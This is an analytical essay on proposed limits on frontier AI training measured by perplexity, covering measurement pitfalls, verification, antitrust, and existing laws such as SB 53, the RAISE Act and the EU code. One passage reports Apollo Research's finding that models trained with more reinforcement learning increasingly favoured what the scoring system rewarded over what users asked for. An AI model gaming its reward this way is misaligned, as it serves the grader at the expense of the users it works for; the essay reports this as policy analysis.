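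*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman has also argued that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do. The clause on careless rivals in OpenAI's 2025 framework allows OpenAI to do this. Deleting the clause would be an easy way to show that he means it, and OpenAI could do so without anyone else's agreement.

### What perplexity measures

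Pachocki wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and estimates which token comes next. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between, so lower scores are better and a perfect predictor would score 1.

Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss. OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and its models began to solve open mathematical problems at around 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief. Assuming the usual natural logarithm, these figures correspond to about 2.7 and 2.1 options per token. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, where predicting the next token would be about as hard as calling a coin toss, but he doesn't know what those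 abilities will be.

This is attractive as a basis for a limit because it summarises a model's general strength before anyone knows what to test for. A test for weapons knowledge can't detect an ability its designers never thought of. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's scores shows competitors more clearly where the company stands, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Twelve days later Anthropic published its own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote there that he was "responding in kind", so OpenAI's disclosure clearly prompted Anthropic's.

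The two curves can't simply go on the same chart, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one company splits the passage into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,600, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.625. Under a common limit of 0.70, the second company would have to stop and the first could continue, although their models are equally good.

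Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, so comparing loss per token would make its models look closer to any limit than OpenAI's. OpenAI staff replied that Pachocki hadn't proposed a specific rule and that adjusting for the difference was easy. They are right that the adjustment is easy, because dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the problem.

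The choice of text is harder to fix. Each company measures loss on its own private code, and some code is easier to predict. A fair comparison would require all of them to use the same text. That text would have to stay secret, because a model trained on it would predict it unusually well. An outside body would probably have to keep the text and run the test.

### How a cap can push effort elsewhere

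Even a perfect measurement of loss would miss much of a model's capability, because it doesn't account for anything that happens after pretraining. In Kaplan's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The difference came from OpenAI's later training.

Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's published scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although a change in how OpenAI divided text into tokens may have distorted the comparison. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's loss would therefore have allowed the company to build GPT-5.2.

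Kaplan worries most that a cap on pretraining alone would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". There is some evidence that it is. Apollo Research reports that in its joint work with OpenAI, as reinforcement learning went on, models increasingly favoured what the scoring system rewarded over what users asked for. A cap meant to make AI safer could therefore push developers towards the part of training most likely to teach models to cheat.

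Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among models with published weights, those with the same pretraining loss improved 52% as fast as the best models did overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the most advanced closed models behave the same way, a cap would at best cut the speed of progress roughly in half. Ivanov is unsure whether they do, and companies that could no longer improve pretraining would probably work harder on everything else.

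Commenting on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that developers could also game the measure by raising a model's perplexity while barely hurting the abilities they cared about. More fundamentally, he objected that a limit on finished models would let developers keep discovering better training methods, which they could use all at once if the agreement collapsed. He would rather limit computing power directly, or require a delay between building a model and using it.

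Computing power is also an incomplete measure, since better methods let a company build a stronger model with the same number of chips. A sensible agreement would therefore use several measures. Pachocki and Kaplan both want a pacing rule. Kaplan mainly objects to basing it on one number, but Pachocki wrote of limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", so their disagreement is smaller than it first appears.

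Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model to help improve future ones is a small version of the delay Stein-Perlman prefers. It applies to use inside the company, which a limit on public releases would not cover.

### Checking who keeps to the limit

A company that secretly exceeded a shared limit would gain more than it does from secretly racing now, because its rivals would be keeping to the limit. The Rupture Brief noted that neither Pachocki's essay nor Altman and Brockman's names an outside body to check compliance. Kaplan's article raises the idea of embedding evaluators in the companies. An inspector would need to see every large training run, including those for models the company never intends to release, and records of how much computing power each run used.

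The current pilot assessments are too narrow to verify that developers are keeping an agreement to hold back, because an assessor who studies one training run can't tell whether there is another. Checks must also be fast, since Fudenberg and Koh found that such an agreement lasts only if each side can detect cheating soon enough.

American antitrust law is another obstacle. It generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and an agreement to delay better models could be seen as such a restriction. A safety motive is not a reliable defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that competition on price would lead to unsafe buildings.

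Judges have reason to be wary of such arguments. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of using an agreement to share pollution-control technology as cover for holding that technology back. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. If AI developers may legally agree on how careful to be, they could also agree that none of them will be more careful than the others, which would end any race to the top.

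Companies can reduce the legal risk by each announcing its own limit, as Anthropic did with its 14-day wait. Kaplan describes the perplexity proposal as one that laboratories could adopt "individually". Separate commitments are easier to defend than a contract, although a court can still infer an agreement if companies talk privately and then act alike. Companies can also lobby together for a law, since American courts generally protect joint lobbying. Congress could exempt a narrow safety agreement under government supervision.

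Developers that don't join a shared limit can catch up with those that do. Suppose the companies that accept a limit are six months ahead of one that refuses, and they slow to half speed. If the outsider keeps to its old pace, it catches up after twelve months. In that time the others make six months' worth of progress, so their lead gives them about six extra months to make it safe. They might get somewhat more, because a follower learns partly by copying and would have less to copy.

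After that, only an agreement that includes the outsider can help, and the most likely outsiders are in China. Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety around the time of a summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). A domestic agreement can still reduce pressure among American companies, which seem to watch one another most closely.

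### Laws that already bind developers

A law can do some of what a shared limit would, with government enforcement and no antitrust problem. Existing rules mostly require companies to write down their safety practices and follow them, but let each company decide how strict those practices are.

| Rule | Who it covers | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the fullest duties for those with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on new models and serious incidents; protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
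| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same companies | Similar, with 72 hours to report a safety incident | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Companies that sign it, as a way to comply with the EU's AI Act | Assess and reduce severe risks; go ahead only if the remaining risk is acceptable | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
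| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six companies that signed | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, a board committee | None |

The European code comes closest to a pause commitment with legal backing, because signatories promise not to proceed when they judge a risk unacceptable. But each company sets its own criteria for what is acceptable. Signing is also voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that refuses must still comply with the AI Act and find another way to show that it does.

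New York's legislature went further in June 2025, passing a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after negotiating changes that removed the ban and brought the Act close to California's law. The ban would have required every large developer to hold back a model that was too dangerous, so it would have addressed the disadvantage of pausing alone much more directly than a duty to publish does.

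At the federal level, companies have made promises, but Congress has not imposed a comparable minimum. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six executives signed on 29 September, covers Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. As written, its requirement for an independent outside auditor is stronger than anything in California's law. But the accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves. According to Mascellino, the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

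The administration has preferred cooperation to regulation, and the vice president restated that position at the signing (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). In December 2025 Trump had already ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Some members of Congress want much stricter rules. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would bar developers from deploying advanced models unless they took part in a federal testing programme.

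### A reason to promise less

Laws that enforce a company's own safety policy give it a reason to promise less. If California can fine a developer for breaking its published framework, every ambitious commitment in that framework is a potential violation. A company that promises little and keeps its word is legally safer than one that promises a lot and occasionally falls short, even if the second company's models are better protected.

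The strength of this incentive depends on the size of the fine. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue might think it has a 10% chance of missing a particular target. In California, a single violation would cost it at most $1 million, so the expected penalty is at most $100,000, which is trivial for a company that size. If the fine were 3% of revenue, or $600 million, the expected penalty would be $60 million, and the company would think hard before making an optional promise. Lawyers may advise caution even in California, because a finding that a company broke its own safety rules could help people who sue it.

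OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote separate documents for regulators, which is consistent with this incentive. OpenAI (2026) keeps its practices "that go beyond current legal requirements" in the Preparedness Framework. Its document for regulators covers released models, and covers internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. This evidence doesn't prove that either company weakened a promise in order to avoid a fine.

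Lawmakers can limit the damage. California requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the public can at least see when a company weakens its commitments. It also prohibits misleading statements about compliance but protects those a company made reasonably and in good faith. A more thorough solution is to set minimums in law, such as an outside test before release or a maximum failure rate for a filter. Companies then couldn't lower their legal duties by promising less. But a legislature may choose a poor test and be slow to replace it, whereas a company can revise its own policy at any time.

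### Who benefits from stricter rules

Sceptics think the leaders favour rules because they can afford the lawyers, auditors and safety teams needed to comply, while cheaper competitors may not be able to. A compliance bill of $5 million is 1% of revenue for a company earning $500 million, but 0.025% for one earning $20 billion. A rule requiring developers to monitor every use of a model would be even harder on companies that publish their weights, since they can't see what people do with downloaded copies.

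Leading companies may also try to shape the rules against each other. Whether or not OpenAI intended it, a perplexity limit that ignored how companies divide text into tokens would have restricted Anthropic first. An agreement that froze everyone at today's level could also protect the leaders' brands and customer bases, because new entrants would struggle to win customers over with a better model.

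The best reply is to look at whom each rule burdens. California's fullest duties start at $500 million in revenue, so start-ups below that threshold don't face them. A ceiling on capability constrains the strongest developers first and lets weaker ones catch up until they reach it too. A company whose only aim was to stay ahead would want the opposite, which is a reason to take Pachocki's proposal more seriously than an offer to be licensed and inspected.

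The leaders also disagree about regulation. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it became law, while Meta and OpenAI lobbied for lighter or more uniform rules. Brockman, who now wants limits on how far AI may surpass people, was a major donor to a political group that campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. His call for limits would be more credible if he also supported a law that could enforce them.
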